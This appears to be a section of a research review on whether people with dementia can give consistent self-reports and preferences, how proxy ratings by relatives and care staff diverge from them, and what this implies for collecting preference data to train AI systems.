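An ICC of 0.82 is high enough for comparing groups but too low for relying on one person's score. Trigg and colleagues cite recommended minimums of 0.7 for groups and 0.9 for individuals. In their data, on a scale from 0 to 96, the average score changed by only 1.6 points over the two weeks, but the standard deviation of the changes was 6, and one person's score moved by 18. If the father's score fell by 8 points after a change in his care, his daughter could not safely conclude that the change had made his life worse.

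Preferences about everyday care also seem fairly consistent. Feinberg and Whitlatch (2001), in *Are persons with cognitive impairment able to state consistent choices*, interviewed 51 people with MMSE scores from 13 to 26 twice within a week and found that they could answer consistently about their preferences, choices and involvement in decisions about daily life. Carpenter, Kissel and Lee, in *Preferences and Life Evaluations of Older Adults With and Without Dementia*, found moderate to good consistency over a week and over a year, though consistency was lower in people with dementia and varied widely from person to person.

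There is less evidence for severe dementia. Burshnic and Bourgeois (2020), in *Supporting Persons With Severe Dementia in Communicating Their Preferences*, asked 21 care-home residents about their preferences twice, a week apart, either in words alone or with photographs and written cues. Neither method had a significant advantage, although a study this small could miss a modest benefit.

Studies of artworks are closer to the task of comparing AI answers, because people choose between things in front of them. Graham, Stockinger and Leder (2013), in *An Island of Stability*, asked 18 people with Alzheimer's disease to rank eight pictures by preference, then rank them again two weeks later. They did this for four kinds of picture and calculated how many places pictures moved on average.

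| Kind of picture | People with Alzheimer's | Healthy older people |
|---|---|---|
| Painted landscapes | 1.53 places | 1.75 places |
| Photographs of landscapes | 1.83 | 1.92 |
| Painted portraits | 1.86 | 1.53 |
| Photographs of faces | 2.17 | 1.55 |

If people arranged the pictures at random each time, the pictures would move by about 2.6 places on average. So people with Alzheimer's had real preferences, and they were significantly less consistent than healthy people only when the pictures were photographs of faces. Seven of the 18 had MMSE scores below 12, and the researchers found no significant difference between them and the others, though the groups were too small to rule one out.

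Healthy participants also changed their minds, so perfect consistency is the wrong standard for people with dementia. *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan* describes an earlier study in which university students rated the attractiveness of faces twice, a week apart, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.74.

The people with Alzheimer's are unlikely to have remembered their first answers and repeated them, which is the usual risk with retests. When Graham and colleagues showed them pairs of pictures and asked which one they had seen before, their answers were no better than chance, so they must have reacted to the pictures in much the same way the second time.

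Kliem, Forster and Leder (2022), in *Aesthetic Preference for Negatively-Valenced Artworks Remains Stable in Pathological Aging*, found a more mixed pattern in 15 people with Alzheimer's, who also failed to recognise the pictures. Their preferences among artworks with a negative mood were as stable as those of healthy people, but their preferences among positive and neutral ones were less stable. Consistency may depend on what people are comparing, so stable preferences between pictures do not guarantee that preferences between paragraphs will be stable too.

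Graham and colleagues also asked people to arrange eight objects by their real size. Only 11% of those with Alzheimer's got the order right, compared with 76% of the healthy group. This fits the view that people lose the ability to answer factual questions before they lose the ability to express preferences, which *Shared decision‐making on a 'life‐and‐care plan' in long‐term care facilities* attributes to earlier research. But some people failed because they misunderstood the task and ranked the objects by preference. Researchers could spot that mistake because the size task has a right answer, whereas it is much harder to tell when someone has misunderstood a question about preferences.

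### Why one cut-off is a poor test

Researchers often use an MMSE score to decide who can answer for themselves, but the suggested cutoffs vary widely. The table includes the DQoL, a 29-question measure for people with dementia, and the EQ-5D-5L, the version of the EQ-5D with five possible answers to each question.

| Questionnaire | Lowest suitable MMSE score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| QOL-AD | About 11 | 155 of 177 people completed it, and the other 22 all scored 10 or below |
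| BASQID | 12 | 59 of 60 people at or above this score completed the questions, with good consistency after two weeks |
| DQoL | 13 | 95% of 99 people who scored above 11 completed it |
| QOL-ACC | 18 or 20 | Number and type of problems when thinking aloud |
| EQ-5D-5L | 23 | A study of care-home residents that Lay and colleagues cite |

Much of this variation probably comes from researchers using different criteria. The limits for the QOL-AD and DQoL reflect who could finish the questionnaire, while the limit for the QOL-ACC reflects who seemed to understand it, which is more demanding. Help from an interviewer also matters. Interviewers usually take people through the QOL-AD, whereas Lay and colleagues gave residents a paper form, and they suggest that people with lower scores might manage with an interviewer. Their limit is also imprecise, because they give it as 20 in their discussion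 and 18 in their conclusion, and only six of their participants had moderate impairment.

Even for a single questionnaire, no MMSE cut-off fully separates people who can answer it from those who can't. Among the residents Beer and colleagues studied, a quarter of those who could rate themselves scored 12 or below, and a quarter of those who couldn't scored 11 or above.

The MMSE's total score combines abilities that matter to different degrees in an interview. In *Not Knowing Where I Am Doesn't Mean I Don't Know What I Like*, Mozley, Huxley and colleagues (1999) tried to interview 213 people who had recently moved into care homes in north-west England and scored at least 10 on the MMSE. They judged that 77.5% could answer most of the questions in a way the interviewer trusted. Many of these people had done badly on the parts of the MMSE that test recall and knowledge of the date. But nobody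 who scored below 3 out of 8 for language, or below 2 out of 5 for attention, could complete a satisfactory interview.

Someone who scored 2 for language and full marks on everything else would have a total of 24. That is above every limit in the table, yet nobody with a language score that low gave a usable interview. Such an uneven result may be rare, but it shows that the total can hide a very poor language score. Mozley and colleagues' judgments also depended on how confident the interviewer was in the answers, and an interviewer might distrust a sincere answer because it is badly expressed.

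A cut-off also treats all of a person's answers alike. A woman who can't say whether she has dignity may be able to say that her hip hurts. Asking the question again in simpler words is a more informative check on a particular answer than looking up her MMSE score.

### Checks for ratings of AI answers

None of these studies involved AI answers, so we can only infer that their methods apply to preference-based training. The most obvious check is to show the user the same pair of answers again some days later. A user who has forgotten their first choice can't repeat it from memory, so choosing the same answer again would be good evidence of a stable preference.

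Disagreement would be harder to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who prefers answer A 73% of the time will make the same choice on two separate occasions with probability:

0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61

So a rater who fits the formula perfectly would still appear to change their mind 39% of the time. If they preferred one answer 95% of the time, they would make the same choice twice about 91% of the time. Repeated pairs are a fairer test of the rater when one answer is clearly more appealing. Even then, repeated pairs can't reveal a consistent mistake, such as always rejecting an answer that recommends a pill reminder.

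The second showing should reverse the order of the answers. Some people in the study by Kinchin and colleagues tended to choose the last option they heard. A user who always did this would look consistent if the order stayed the same. With the order reversed, that user would choose a different answer the second time, while a user choosing at random would repeat their first answer about half the time and a user with a strong preference would nearly always repeat it.

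Developers could also test comprehension by including a few pairs in which only one answer addresses the user's question. This is loosely comparable to checking whether QoL ratings fall when people are in pain. A user who often picks the irrelevant answer is probably not following the task, at least in that format or on that day.

Shorter texts should help because a reader has to keep the first answer in mind while reading the second, whereas the pictures in the art studies stayed on the table. Gridley and colleagues mention a study in which people who reported more cognitive problems took longer over questions with more syllables and more abstract ideas. But shortening an answer changes it. Someone might prefer the short version but dislike the full one, or the short version might leave out an important warning.

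Offering fewer answers at a time should also make the task easier. Kliem and colleagues found in a pilot study that people with dementia struggled to arrange eight objects by size, so the researchers showed them two at a time instead. But a user can pick one of two answers without understanding either. A "can't say" button would let people decline to choose, as the resident who wanted to write "N/A" needed to do. Developers should also record whether anyone helped the user choose, because otherwise a relative's opinion could enter the training data as the user's own.

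## How proxy ratings differ from self-reports, and why

When someone with dementia can't complete a questionnaire, a proxy often answers instead. Proxies usually rate the quality of life (QoL) of people with dementia lower than those people do themselves. The size of the gap depends on what researchers ask the proxy, who the proxy is and probably how advanced the dementia is.

Engel and colleagues pooled 96 studies that reported average self-ratings and average proxy ratings from the same patient-proxy pairs on the same questionnaire. Many studies reported several averages, such as for different dates or individual questions, so the meta-analysis has 635 observations. The table shows the standardized mean difference (SMD) for each perspective. A positive SMD means that patients gave higher ratings than proxies did.

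| What proxies gave | Observations | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own view (proxy-proxy) | 501 | 0.532 | 0.456 to 0.609 |
| The answer they thought the patient would give (proxy-patient) | 62 | 0.250 | 0.116 to 0.384 |
| Not stated | 72 | 0.594 | 0.469 to 0.718 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an SMD of 0.532 means the average proxy rating is lower than about 70% of patients' own ratings. The gap varied far more between studies than chance would explain, so a new study could easily find a much larger or smaller one.

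The SMD of 0.532 probably understates the gap in total scores. About two-thirds of the proxy-proxy observations (329 of 501) are averages for single questions, and the gap on a single question tends to be small compared with how much people's answers vary. On the full 13-question QOL-AD, the average gap was 4.18 points. Standard deviations on the QOL-AD are often around 6, which would make the SMD about 0.7.

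There is much less evidence on how well individual patient-proxy pairs agree. Only six studies provided intraclass correlations (ICCs), and the 17 ICCs averaged 0.30, which counts as poor agreement. The average was 0.26 when proxies gave their own view and 0.36 when they answered as they thought the patient would.

The gap seems to widen as dementia progresses. When proxies gave their own view, the SMD was 0.389 in mild dementia, 0.736 in moderate and 1.277 in severe. But only seven of the 635 observations came from groups with severe dementia, and proxies answered as they thought the patient would in only one of those seven. The people in these groups were probably also unusual, because the meta-analysis included only people who gave self-reports, which many people with severe dementia can't do.

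A large European study casts some doubt on the link between dementia severity and the gap between self-reports and proxy ratings. Römhild, Fleischer and colleagues (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)*, compared the two for 1,330 people with dementia. After adjusting for care setting, psychiatric symptoms and everyday functioning, they found no link between cognitive test scores and the size of the gap. But dementia also affects everyday functioning, so adjusting for functioning may have removed part of the effect.

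### How the question changes the answer

The pooled figures suggest that the gap falls by about half, from 0.532 to 0.250, when proxies are asked to answer as the patient would. But studies that used different wordings also used different questionnaires. Of the 62 proxy-patient observations, 36 came from versions of the DEMQOL, while none of the proxy-proxy observations did. The questionnaires could therefore account for part of the difference.

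The DEMQOL is also the main apparent exception to the rule that proxies give lower ratings. Patients averaged 92.2 on it and proxies 94.3, but this may be because the patient's version has 28 questions and the proxy's has 31. If each question scores from 1 to 4 in both versions, patients averaged 3.29 per question and proxies 3.04, so patients gave the higher ratings. This comparison is rough because the questions aren't identical, but it suggests that the raw totals are misleading. They would also have made the pooled proxy-patient gap look smaller than it was.

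Proxies do not always score higher than patients on the DEMQOL, even in raw totals. *Patient and caregiver perspectives on quality of life in dementia* describes 272 South Asian patient-carer pairs in which patients averaged 79.7 and carers 70.6. The patient's total was higher in 207 pairs, the carer's in 60, and five pairs tied.

Comparing the two wordings on a single questionnaire avoids this problem. On the QOL-AD, the pooled gap was 4.30 points when proxies answered as the patient would (three studies) and 4.18 when they gave their own view (67 studies). The wording seemed to make no difference, but the first figure comes from very few studies, and the two figures come from different patients.

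The best test is to ask the same proxies both questions, and three studies did this. *Quality of life in Alzheimer's disease* (Bosboom, Alfonso and colleagues, 2012) used the QOL-AD with the family carers of 80 people with mild or moderate Alzheimer's. *Quality of life assessments in nursing homes* (Leontjevas, Teerenstra and colleagues, 2016) used the EQ-5D. *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses* (Hutchinson, Khadka and colleagues, 2024) used the QOL-ACC with 63 residents of Australian care homes and their relatives; 41 of the residents had cognitive impairment.

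| Study | Self-report | Proxy answering as the patient would | Proxy's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosboom and colleagues (QOL-AD, 13 to 52) | 34.7 | 32.1 | 29.5 |
| Leontjevas and colleagues (EQ-5D index, best score 1) | 0.609 | 0.555 | 0.492 |
| Hutchinson and colleagues (QOL-ACC index, best score 1) | 0.768 | 0.642 | 0.666 |

When proxies answered as the patient would, the gap shrank by half in the QOL-AD study and by slightly more than half in the EQ-5D study. In the Australian study the gap grew a little, though the difference between the two proxy averages was not statistically significant. The relatives in that study always gave their own view first, which may have influenced their second answers. Pair by pair, though, their ratings agreed slightly better with the residents' own when they answered as the resident would (0.557 against 0.507, where 1 is perfect agreement). The proxy-patient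 wording probably narrows the gap, but by less than the pooled figures suggest.

In all three studies, proxies gave lower ratings than patients even when they tried to predict the patients' answers (the proxy-patient perspective). They may have underestimated how well patients thought their lives were going, or slipped back into giving their own opinion. These lower ratings are prediction errors because the proxies were trying to match the patients' own answers. When proxies give their own view, a lower rating isn't necessarily an error.

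Engel and colleagues recommend the proxy-patient wording when researchers want the perspective of someone who can no longer answer, and the proxy-proxy wording when they want the proxy's own view. They also found that 18 of the 96 studies didn't make the perspective clear. This suggests that AI developers should tell annotators whether to choose the answer a user would prefer or the one they think is better for the user. If the instructions leave this open, the data will mix predictions with opinions, and nobody will be able to separate them later.

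### Errors in both directions

Proxy ratings average a few points below self-reports, but individual pairs can differ by much more, and in either direction. In the 1,330 pairs that Römhild and colleagues studied, people with dementia rated their quality of life at an average of 33.2 on the QOL-AD and proxies rated it at 29.8, a gap of 3.4 points. The limits of agreement, the range that should contain about 95% of the individual differences, ran from 15.7 points below the patient's rating to 8.5 points above it.

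The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a difference of up to 3 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, only about a third of the pairs were within that limit, and the proxy gave the higher rating in nearly three pairs out of ten. Adding 3.4 points to every proxy score would remove the average difference but leave most of this disagreement.

The same thing happened on individual questions. Patients and proxies both rated the patient's money at 2.5 out of 4 on average, but agreement between individual patients and their proxies was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.10).

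The wider the limits of agreement, the less closely patients' and carers' ratings match. The limits are designed to contain about 95% of pairs however badly people agree, but researchers sometimes take having few pairs outside them as a sign of good agreement. According to Römhild and colleagues, this is why Bosboom and colleagues concluded that patients and carers agreed within an acceptable range. When carers in the Bosboom study answered as the patient would, the limits ran from 15 points below the patient's rating to 9.5 above it.

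The errors may also follow a pattern. *Health‐related Quality of Life in People living with Dementia* (Buchholz, Engel and colleagues, 2025) compared the EQ-5D answers of 174 people with dementia with their carers' ratings of them. The average index was 0.75 from patients' answers and 0.68 from carers', and only nine pairs (5%) gave identical answers to all five questions. Carers tended to rate patients as worse off than the patients did when patients reported no problems, and as better off when patients reported problems.

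Some of this difference is unavoidable. If the father reports no problems with walking, his daughter can only agree or give a worse rating. Even carers who answered at random would underrate people at the top of the scale and overrate people at the bottom. A more informative finding is that carers chose the middle options about twice as often as patients did, particularly for mobility, self-care and usual activities. Buchholz and colleagues think carers may do this when uncertain.

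Care staff show a similar pattern. Parker, Petrou and colleagues (2017), in *Can care staff accurately assess health-related quality of life*, compared the EQ-5D ratings of 556 residents of English care homes with ratings by staff. Only 23% of the residents had a recorded diagnosis of dementia, though 71% had some cognitive impairment. The averages were close, at 0.56 for residents and 0.51 for staff, but they concealed large differences between groups:

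| Residents | Staff rating compared with self-report |
|---|---|
| No depressive symptoms | 0.134 lower |
| Severe depressive symptoms | 0.222 higher |
| No cognitive impairment | 0.097 higher |
| MMSE score below 18 | 0.192 lower |

Staff also overrated the quality of life (QoL) of residents in severe pain. The groups with the worst symptoms were small (the severe depression group had 22 residents), and the limits of the scale again explain part of the pattern. Residents supplied both their depression scores and their QoL ratings, which may exaggerate the link between the two.

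Relying on staff ratings could make an effective treatment look much less effective than it is. Each extra point on the 15-point depression scale was associated with a drop of 0.033 in residents' own ratings but only 0.010 in staff ratings. If the same figures apply when a resident recovers, a treatment that lowered the depression score by 4 points would raise the resident's own rating by about 0.13 and the staff rating by about 0.04. Researchers who used only staff ratings would then miss more than two-thirds of the benefit residents reported.

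The results for cognitive impairment help explain why the gap might widen with severity. Among otherwise similar residents, those with an MMSE score 10 points lower rated themselves about 0.09 higher, while staff ratings hardly differed. So the widening came from the residents' answers. Either adaptation or lost insight could explain this.

### Carers' own lives and moods

Some carers may project their own situation onto the person they care for. An unhappy daughter, for example, might assume that her father is unhappy too. Arons, Krabbe and colleagues (2013), in *Quality of life in dementia*, looked for this in 175 people with dementia who lived at home and their carers. The carers rated their own health and gave their own view of the patient's health at the start of the study and again after 6 and 12 months.

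Carers rated their own health and the patient's on a scale from 0 (the worst health imaginable) to 100 (the best). They also answered the EQ-5D's five questions about each person, and the researchers turned the answers into an index. The table shows how strongly carers' ratings of themselves correlated with their ratings of the patient.

| | Start | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale from 0 to 100 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
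| EQ-5D index | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

All three correlations on the subjective scale were statistically significant, and none on the index were. If carers project, they seem to do it mainly when they sum up someone's health in one number, and less when they answer specific questions such as whether the person can wash and dress. The effect also looks modest, since the highest correlation, 0.43, corresponds to only about 18% of the variation in ratings, and the lowest to 4%.

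These correlations have possible explanations other than projection. A couple may share a damp house, money worries or a recent bereavement that leaves both of them worse off. Looking after someone who is very unwell can also damage a carer's own health. And some people give high marks to everything on a scale from 0 to 100. Arons and colleagues did not adjust for the patients' own ratings, which might have helped separate projection from shared circumstances.

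The researchers also tried to predict carers' ratings of the patient from the carer's age, sex and satisfaction with 13 parts of the carer's own life. Carers who rated their own life as a whole one step higher (for example "good" instead of "fair") rated the patient 5.8 points higher out of 100, which is consistent with projection. But carers who rated their own finances one step higher rated the patient 5.5 points lower, the opposite of what projection would produce. Together, the carer characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in carers' ratings of the patient.

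Projection alone also can't explain why proxy ratings are low. On the scale from 0 to 100, carers rated their own health at 78.8 on average, patients rated theirs at 72.8, and carers rated the patients at 65.3. If carers were mixing their own score into the patient's, their ratings of patients would be pulled up towards 78.8. Projection could still explain why some carers give lower ratings than others.

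The strain of caring is a more plausible explanation for the low ratings. Among the 854 carers in the European study who looked after someone at home, Römhild and colleagues found that a burden score one standard deviation higher was associated with a gap about 1.6 points wider on the QOL-AD. In the same model, greater distress about the patient's behaviour seemed to narrow the gap, but the researchers attribute this to overlap between the burden and distress measures, since each on its own was associated with a wider gap.

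Smaller studies found similar results. *Caregiver rating bias in mild cognitive impairment and mild Alzheimer's disease* (Pfeifer, Drobetz and colleagues, 2013) found that carers' burden helped to explain disagreements about quality of life, apathy and everyday functioning in 101 patient-carer pairs. *Factors associated with the variability in caregiver assessments* (2013) found that, for 221 people with Alzheimer's, burdened and depressed carers rated patients' quality of life and psychiatric symptoms more negatively. Carers' characteristics accounted for about 27% of the variation in quality-of-life ratings but only 10% of the variation in ratings of everyday functioning, which suggests that a carer's state of mind has less influence on concrete judgments.

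Carer burden leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. Römhild and colleagues' full model for home carers, which included burden, distress, the carer's own health and the patient's symptoms, accounted for only 8% of the variation in the gap between proxy ratings and self-reports. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since disagreement may add to the burden.

A third rater can help separate a carer's bias from the patient's real condition. Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia*, reviewed 16 studies of proxy ratings in care homes. In one of these, the 351-resident Australian study, staff who were more distressed gave residents lower ratings (regression coefficient −10.5). Relatives also gave lower ratings to residents whose staff were more distressed (coefficient −4.6).

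Relatives don't directly feel a care worker's distress, so the link between that distress and relatives' ratings suggests that these residents, or the homes they lived in, really were doing worse. The much stronger link with staff ratings suggests that distress also biased the staff's judgment. On this reading, only part of the link between distress and staff ratings is bias.

### The life the person used to have

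Proxies and patients may agree about the facts but judge them by different standards. Engel and colleagues cite interviews in which people with dementia tended to compare themselves with their peers, while carers compared them with how they used to be. A father may think he is doing well for a man of 82 with dementia, while his daughter rates him lower because she remembers him running a business.

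*Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) found the same habit in interviews with 12 relatives and 12 staff from English care homes. Relatives talked about what the resident had lost, including independence, choice and the relationship the two of them once had. One niece thought her uncle had "no life at all" compared with what he used to be. Relatives who had come to terms with the changes gave better ratings. One daughter was surprised to find her mother dancing and singing with the carers.

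Interviews show how people explain their ratings, which may not be how they arrived at them. The EQ-5D is a more indirect test because one question asks about "usual activities", and people can disagree about what is usual. *Enhancing HRQoL assessment for economic evaluation in dementia populations* (Hussain, Keetharuth and colleagues, 2025) analysed EQ-5D ratings from three studies, one of them in care homes. The table shows how many people in the care-home study thought the resident had no problems.

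| | Residents | Staff | Relatives and friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual activities | 77% | 63% | 20% |
| Self-care | 67% | 13% | 6% |

Residents completed only about a third of their questionnaires, so their answers describe a less impaired group than the staff and relative columns do. Comparing the two rows is therefore more informative than comparing the columns. Staff ratings were close to relatives' ratings on self-care, where everyone can see whether a resident needs help to wash, but much closer to residents' ratings on usual activities. This would make sense if staff and residents took "usual" to mean ordinary life in the home, while relatives took it to mean the person's earlier life.

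In the survey that accompanied the interviews, Robertson and colleagues found that both relatives and staff rated QoL higher when dementia was more severe, once the analysis allowed for psychiatric symptoms and agitation. This doesn't fit so well with the idea that relatives judge mainly by what the person has lost. If they did, they should give their lowest ratings to people with the most severe dementia. The researchers suggest that proxies may have thought residents suffered less if they were less aware of their dependence.

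The survey also found that spouses gave higher ratings than sons, daughters and other relatives. Robertson and colleagues suggest that spouses remember the difficult period just before the move into care, whereas children may be comparing the resident with a parent they knew long ago. But the European study found no significant difference between spouses and children in how far their ratings were from the patient's own.

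The effect of length of stay is also unclear. Relatives in the English survey gave higher ratings when the resident had lived in the home for longer, perhaps because both resident and relative had adjusted, but a study in Robertson and colleagues' earlier review found lower ratings after longer stays. A direct test would be to ask some relatives to compare the person with others at the same stage of dementia, ask other relatives to compare the person with their former self, and measure how much the two groups' ratings differ.

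### What other people can see

A proxy can see someone struggle to walk but can't feel their pain or anxiety. If this explains much of the disagreement, proxies and the people they rate should agree most about visible things. Hussain and colleagues found some support for this among people with dementia and their relatives or friends, whose agreement (kappa) was 0.55 for mobility and 0.30 for anxiety or depression.

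The other questions don't fit this pattern. Kappa was 0.42 for pain, the same as for self-care, and 0.26 for usual activities, the lowest of the five. Buchholz and colleagues also found the lowest agreement on usual activities (0.23) and the highest on pain or discomfort (0.40). Usual activities are easier to see than pain, so visibility can't be the whole explanation. Patients may tell their carers about pain, and a clear question may produce better agreement than an ambiguous question about something visible.

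In the European study, agreement between self-reports and carers' ratings was low on nearly every QOL-AD question. Kappa was 0.26 for marriage, 0.15 for the ability to do chores, 0.11 for both physical health and mood, and 0.02 for life as a whole. Agreement was no lower for mood, which is supposed to be hard to observe, than for physical health. Kappa was only 0.06 for memory, which carers have many chances to observe.

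The low agreement on memory probably has more to do with patients' insight than with what carers can see. Among people living at home, patients and carers differed most on three questions about abilities: memory, chores and the ability to do things for fun. Patients rated themselves about 0.7 points higher than carers did on each, out of 4. Together, these questions account for almost half of the 4.7-point gap in the total score. The gap was 0.3 points on mood, and there was none on living situation or money.

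Lost insight would produce this pattern, but so could comparison with the past, since chores and hobbies are among the things people with dementia lose. A burdened carer may also be especially aware of chores.

Proxies may be better at judging feelings when they try to take the person's point of view. In the study by Hutchinson and colleagues, agreement about emotional well-being rose from 0.29 when relatives gave their own view to 0.41 when they answered as they thought the resident would. Agreement about pain management fell from 0.20 to 0.08. With only 63 pairs, both changes could easily be due to chance.

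### Relatives and paid staff

Relatives usually know more than staff about the person's past but less about their days in the home. In the meta-analysis, the gap between self-reports and proxies' own views was slightly larger for relatives (standardized mean difference 0.556) than for staff (0.446). When proxies answered as the patient would, the gap was almost the same for relatives (0.228) and staff (0.232). However, the staff figure comes from only eight observations.

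Studies that ask relatives and staff about the same residents give a fairer comparison. Robertson and colleagues' review found four such studies, with 1,290 participants, and no overall difference between relatives' and staff ratings. The pooled effect size was 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.19, so any average difference is probably small. Relatives and staff can still disagree about individual residents. In one of the four studies, the intraclass correlation (ICC) between their ratings was below 0.4.

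The later English survey compared about 1,050 pairs of staff and relative ratings from 86 care homes, using the DEMQOL's proxy version. Staff gave a median score of 104 and relatives 101, on a scale from 31 to 124. Robertson and colleagues note that this difference is smaller than the roughly 6 points usually considered meaningful. But when asked for a single overall rating, 28% of relatives called the resident's QoL poor, compared with 11% of staff. Staff and relatives' scores correlated at only 0.35.

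These findings may be compatible. The DEMQOL has many specific questions, and relatives and staff may answer most of them similarly. Comparisons with the past and beliefs about care homes can more easily influence a judgment of someone's whole life. One wife recalled that her husband had asked her before they married never to put him in a care home.

The European study found a much bigger difference between the two kinds of proxy. Staff rated care-home residents 1 point lower than the residents rated themselves, while family and friends rated people living at home 4.7 points lower. Römhild and colleagues couldn't tell whether this came from the proxies or the setting, because staff did all the proxy ratings in care homes and none at home. In a Taiwanese study they mention, relatives rated people in both settings, and the gap was smaller at home. That makes it more likely that the larger gap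 in the European study came from relatives doing the rating rather than from living at home.

Staff had a smaller average gap than carers at home, but they were no more accurate about individuals. Their limits of agreement ran from 13.4 points below the resident's rating to 11.4 above it, a range of 24.8 points. For carers at home, the limits ran from 16.2 below to 6.7 above, a range of 22.9. Staff errors were just as widely scattered, but they cancelled out more in the average because they were balanced more evenly around zero.

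Professional proxies sometimes track self-reports better than relatives do. Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia*, studied 382 people aged 75 and over who received home care in Japan. Home-care nurses' ratings were more closely associated with the patients' own reports than relatives' ratings were. However, patients and proxies answered different questionnaires, and only 124 nurses took part, compared with 248 relatives.

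Staff have a different reason to be biased, because a rating of a resident's life can feel like a rating of their own work. One nurse told Robertson and colleagues, "I want to say everyone's got an amazing quality of life here". Staff often equated good care with a good life, even though a resident can be clean, safe and well fed and still wish to be somewhere else. Relatives were more likely to object to equating the two.

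The 351-resident Australian study suggests that staff might therefore overlook restraint when they rate residents. Relatives gave clearly lower ratings when researchers had observed the resident under restraint (a coefficient of −6.2), and the residents' own ratings were lower too. For staff the coefficient was −1.7, with a confidence interval from −6.9 to 3.7. That interval includes zero, but it is wide enough that staff may have reacted almost as strongly as relatives did. Staff may also have seen a restraint such as a fixed tray table as a safety measure and part of good care.

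## What can be inferred when two raters disagree

Like the anosognosia questionnaire, a gap between patients' and carers' ratings of quality of life doesn't show who is mistaken, however many families take part. To work that out, researchers need another kind of information or an assumption about one of the raters.

### One gap and two unknown biases

Suppose that each person with dementia has a true quality of life, θ, measured in points on the QOL-AD. Each rating is then θ plus a bias and some random error:

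- self-report = θ + b_s + random error
- proxy rating = θ + b_p + random error

A positive bias means that the ratings run too high, and a negative one that they run too low. Over many families the random errors average out to roughly zero, which leaves:

average self-report − average proxy rating = b_s − b_p

The true state θ has cancelled out. Say patients average 34.2 and proxies 30.0, a gap of 4.2 points, which is about the size that Engel and colleagues found across QOL-AD studies. Each row of this table fits those averages perfectly:

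| Bias of self-reports (b_s) | Bias of proxy ratings (b_p) | True average |
|---|---|---|
| +4.2 | 0 | 30.0 |
| 0 | −4.2 | 34.2 |
| +2.1 | −2.1 | 32.1 |
| −3.0 | −7.2 | 37.2 |
| +6.0 | +1.8 | 28.2 |

In statistical terms, the two biases are not identifiable. The last two rows show that the truth may not lie between the two averages. For example, if patients forget their bad nights and their daughters aren't there to see them, both sets of ratings will be too high.

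This is a problem for the rule that gives the patient's score twice the weight of the carer's. The bias of the combined score is (2b_s + b_p)/3, which is +2.8 in the first row, −1.4 in the second and +0.7 in the third. With a gap of 4.2 points, the rule gives the right average only if patients rate their lives 1.4 points too high and carers rate them 2.8 points too low. There may be good reasons to give the patient's view more weight, but they would have to come from something other than the two sets of scores.

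Another assumption of the model is that both people are rating the same thing. If the daughter compares her father with the man he used to be, her different standard becomes part of b_p even though she has made no mistake. Whoever uses the model has to decide what θ stands for. If θ means how life seems to the father, his honest answer to a question he understood has almost no bias by definition.

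Comparisons over time are easier, because a constant bias cancels when researchers subtract an earlier rating from a later one. A bias that is the same in both groups of a randomised trial also cancels when the groups are compared. But biases can change. A treatment that restored some insight might lower patients' ratings while their lives improved, and the English care-home study suggests that staff bias depends on how depressed a resident is.

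Preference-based training presumably has the same problem. Suppose users with dementia choose a reassuring answer over a cautious one 73% of the time, while clinicians choosing for them pick the reassuring one 38% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward for the reassuring answer minus the reward for the cautious one is about +1 based on the users' choices and about −0.5 based on the clinicians'. Training should favour the reassuring answer if the users are unbiased and the cautious one if the clinicians are. More comparisons would make both percentages more precise but would not show which group, if either, is unbiased.

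### Disagreement that isn't random

Averages use only part of the data, so researchers can also look at how ratings vary from patient to patient. If the two raters' errors are unrelated, any variation their ratings share must come from real differences between patients.

Suppose both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 6, so each has a variance of 36, and they correlate at 0.3, close to the average agreement in the pooled studies. The shared variance is 0.3 × 36, or 10.8. Under the model, the other 25.2 is error in each rater's scores.

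For patients, most of that "error" can't be random. On the BASQID questionnaire, self-reports two weeks apart had an intraclass correlation of 0.82, which would make about 29.5 of the 36 units of variance stable. Subtracting the 10.8 shared with proxies leaves 18.7, so roughly half the variation in self-reports would repeat two weeks later but not appear in the proxies' ratings. The figures come from different questionnaires and patients, so this is only an illustration.

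Some of that stable half may be personal bias, if certain patients always deny their problems, and some may be real features of patients' lives that proxies don't notice, but the ratings look the same in either case.

### Putting two questionnaires on one scale

Answers to individual questions contain more information than total scores. In *Proxy reporting of health-related quality of life for people with dementia*, Smith, Hendriks and colleagues used the answers of 1,434 patients and 1,030 carers at 78 memory clinics to link the two versions of the DEMQOL. Their method, Rasch analysis, places people and questions on the same scale.

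For a question with two possible answers, the Rasch model is:

P(untroubled answer) = σ(θ − d)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, but it compares a person's quality of life, θ, with a question's position, d, rather than two AI answers. Both θ and d are measured in logits. Someone at 0.866 logits has about a 70% chance of giving the untroubled answer to a question at zero. DEMQOL questions have four answers, from "a lot" to "not at all", so each question has several thresholds where one answer becomes more likely than the next.

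The question with the highest position, at 1.04 logits, was about wanting to do things but being unable to. People were likely to answer "not at all" only if their quality of life was fairly good. The question with the lowest position, at −1.64, was for carers and was about whether the patient worried about keeping clean. Carers reported little worry even for many patients who were doing badly overall.

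The researchers built their conversion table in six steps:

1. **Combine the answers.** The two versions have 59 questions between them, and 15 appear in both. Each patient's answers and each carer's answers went in as separate records.
2. **Remove questions that don't belong on the line.** Earlier work had shown that questions about positive emotions measured something different. Removing them left 23 self-report questions and 26 proxy questions, with 12 in common.
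3. **Tidy the answer options.** On eight questions, people had not used the four options in the expected order, so the researchers rescored them.
4. **Anchor the scale.** The researchers fixed the positions of the 12 shared questions using patients' answers. The remaining questions took their positions relative to those 12.
5. **Check for differences between groups.** A question works differently by reporter if patients and carers answer it differently even when their other answers put the patient at the same point on the line.
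6. **Match the totals.** A self-report total and a proxy total are equivalent if they correspond to the same number of logits.

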